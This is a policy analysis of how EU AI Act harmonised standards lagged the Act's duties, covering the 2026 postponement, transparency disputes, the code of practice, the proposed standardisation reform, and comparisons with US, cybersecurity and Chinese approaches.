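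On 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support it by April 2025. In September 2024 they reported significant delays. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. On 23 June 2025 the European Commission replaced its request for standards, partly because the first one had described a draft law that had since changed. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. It set a deadline of 31 August, only ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

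Europe's standards bodies couldn't simply adopt the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission found that its concept of risk differed too much from the one in the EU AI Act. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The European replacement, EN 18286, came out 31 months after ISO/IEC 42001.

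In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, or 12 months after for regulated products, but no later than a fixed date for each group. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, moved the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started.

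CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), and its citation took effect on 14 October. It was still the only harmonised standard for the Act on 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service last updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025). JTC 21's other published standards do not give a presumption of conformity under the Act.

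The table shows how long firms would have had between the standards and the duties at each stage.

| Stage | Standards ready | Time before duties for Annex III uses | Time before duties for Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request, original duty dates | 30 April 2025 | 15 months | 27 months |
| Second request, original duty dates | 31 August 2025 | 11 months | 23 months |
| CEN-CENELEC's later target, original duty dates | End of 2026 | Standards 5 months late | 7 months |
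| The same target, amended duty dates | End of 2026 | 11 months | 19 months |
| EN 18286 as cited, amended duty dates | 14 October 2026 | 14 months | 22 months |

All but the last row leave out the Commission's review, which took about three months for EN 18286. The latest safe date for finishing a standard is therefore

duty date − preparation time − review time

If firms need the time the Commission proposed, six months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, CEN-CENELEC has to finish the standards by early March 2027 for Annex III and early May 2027 for Annex I. It aims to finish by the end of 2026, which would leave only two months to spare for Annex III. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would probably have to extend it for any standards finished after that date.

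### Was the postponement justified?

Parliament and the Council justify the new dates by citing late standards and member states that had not set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act requires. They say these delays together made compliance more burdensome than expected and put the duties' effective start at risk. On this reading, the amendment mostly postponed duties for which firms had no agreed way to show compliance.

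The argument is sound but easy to overstate, because a firm can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard, and for most Annex III uses it assesses its own compliance. Missing standards matter more for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, because without a standard the provider must hire an outside assessor. Some countries had not yet appointed any assessors, and publishing the standards on time would not have changed that.

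Critics object to the amendment for opposite reasons. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. People who want stronger protection can object that the amendment rewarded firms for waiting, since those that prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance early while the others gained 16 months.

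The delay will also last longer than 16 months for some systems. A provider that puts one unit of a system on the market before the duties start can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. If 300 new models of Annex III systems reach the market each year, the amendment exempts about 400 more of them. Many AI systems change often enough to lose the exemption soon, but a provider now has a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that would make the system safer.

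The fixed dates give better incentives than the Commission's original proposal. Under that proposal, each month of delay in the standards could have postponed the duties by a month, and some of the companies that would have benefited supply experts to the committee. With fixed dates, a delay in the standards leaves firms less time to prepare.

But firms have already seen the date postponed once. Suppose compliance costs €1 million if a firm starts now and €1.5 million if it has to rush. A firm that waits pays nothing for now if the date is postponed again, so it will expect waiting to cost less if it thinks the chance of another postponement is above one third.

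Parliament and the Council could have postponed fewer requirements. The amendment delayed all the high-risk requirements together, including those on record-keeping, accuracy and robustness. A firm needs an agreed test to show that its system is accurate enough, but it can start keeping logs with much less guidance. Starting the record-keeping duty in 2026 would have given standards writers over a year of evidence before the other duties began.

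### Public access to the drafts

If a standard has legal effects, the public has a stronger claim to know who wrote it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the AI standards to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

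The Commission replied that it did not have the affiliations. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In 2024, the Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. But the European Ombudsman noted in May 2026 that the Court had not decided whether that interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

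The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudswoman made several non-binding suggestions for greater openness and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to adopt them.

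Under the Commission's legal position, the public gains its clearest right to see a standard when the Commission cites it, which is also when the text becomes hardest to change. Outsiders can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the main choices are already in the draft.

Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* describes a wider dilemma for the Commission, which delegates technical rules partly because committees can update standards more easily than legislators can amend laws, but also wants control over politically sensitive choices. They drew on documents, conferences and ten interviews, though most of the people they spoke to would only talk off the record. They found that the Commission was unusually active in the AI working groups, especially on fundamental rights, and warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. Seven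 Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. The more they influence the text, the harder it is to defend closed meetings on the grounds that standardisation is private.

### Common specifications and the code of practice

The AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. A firm that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

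A common specification avoids the long search for consensus but loses some of the practical knowledge that companies bring to a committee. Threatening to write one may be more useful than writing it, because a set date for outside intervention can break a deadlock, as in Farrell and Simcoe's model. The Commission could have promised to start drafting on 1 September 2025, the day after the second deadline, which would have left it 11 months before the duties were originally due to begin.

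By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, although it could already fine their developers. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The drafting took just over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025, and missed the legal deadline by ten weeks. EN 18286 took almost 41 months from the first request to citation, though it also had to pass national votes and a legal review.

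The code of practice gives developers weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard because it does not create a presumption of conformity. Developers can still use it to demonstrate compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

One part of the code shows how a broad duty can start before its details are settled. Developers of the most capable models must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added priorities and a checklist for applying these terms. The Commission can revise a checklist without changing the duty, but a company may organise its staff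 one way in 2025 and learn in 2026 that it had misread the code.

The Act reduced this problem by starting the duties in August 2025 but allowing fines only a year later. Developers had only three weeks with the finished code before the duties applied, but almost 13 months before the Commission could fine them.

### The October 2026 reform proposal

On 7 October 2026, the European Commission proposed a new law on European standardisation. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) says the current system, which dates from 2012, has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

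Four years is still too long for a clause that depends on what AI models can do. If ability doubles every four months, it doubles 18 times in six years and 12 times in four, which is still a roughly 4,000-fold increase. EN 18286 already took less time than the proposed average, although the two figures may not cover the same steps.

Other parts of the proposal would help AI standards more. Firms could use interim documents to support a claim of conformity while a committee finishes the full standard, and the Commission could use specifications from outside the three official European bodies more often. Both changes would suit test sets that another organisation maintains. An interim document could become hard to replace, so it should have an expiry date. The proposal also sets clearer deadlines, makes common specifications a fallback for specific cases and adds duties on transparency and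 participation.

Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the law, so it is unlikely to help with the standards due before December 2027.

### Three other ways to order duties and standards

Legislators elsewhere have put duties and technical texts in a different order, as has the EU itself in cybersecurity.

| Law | Duties start | First technical text | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | General standard, 18 November 2026 | Standard first, by almost 13 months |
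| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Each developer's own framework | Both together |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Each developer's own framework | Both together |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Technical document, 29 February 2024 | Duty first, by more than six months |

**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers products with digital elements, from routers to password managers. The Commission requested standards in February 2025, after the law was final, so the committees did not have to work from a changing draft. The first standard took 21 months, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets general principles. More than 30 others are in preparation, including detailed standards for particular products.

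The law also separates its duties by how much they depend on standards. Manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, 15 months before the main duties apply. The AI Act's amendment could have split its duties in the same way.

The detailed standards may still arrive too late. Firms may have the general principles for a year but get the requirements for their own product just before the deadline. The Commission would then have to choose again between enforcing duties that firms find hard to interpret and postponing the deadline.

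California and New York impose safety duties on AI developers without waiting for standards bodies to finish their work. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. A framework under SB 53 must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and accepted industry practice, but the law names no particular standard. New standards can therefore influence the frameworks without any change to the law. This also avoids the objection to undated references, because the developer decides what to adopt.

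That freedom is also the main weakness, because a developer can reduce its risk of fines by promising less. Regulators also can't easily compare frameworks that use different tests and thresholds. Incident reports depend less on the developer's own choices. California generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life, while New York allows 72 hours. A standards committee could later use these reports to learn which promises made a difference.

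**China** started with broad duties and added technical detail in stages. The interim measures required providers of public generative AI services to prevent illegal content and, in some cases, to pass a security assessment. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, then published a technical document explaining how to carry out the assessment. When a national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025, companies and regulators had 20 months of experience with the earlier text.

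The technical document sets numerical pass marks. Testers draw questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything. The document also recommends updating the question bank every month, so the questions can change while the pass marks stay fixed.

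The drawback of this order is that a provisional text can become compulsory in practice. The document was not formally binding, but regulators could use it when deciding whether to let a service operate, and a company had little reason to argue. During the six months before it came out, providers had duties but no detailed published test, so they depended on officials' judgement. Many of the tests also check for content that the Chinese government prohibits, including political content. High scores on them are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.
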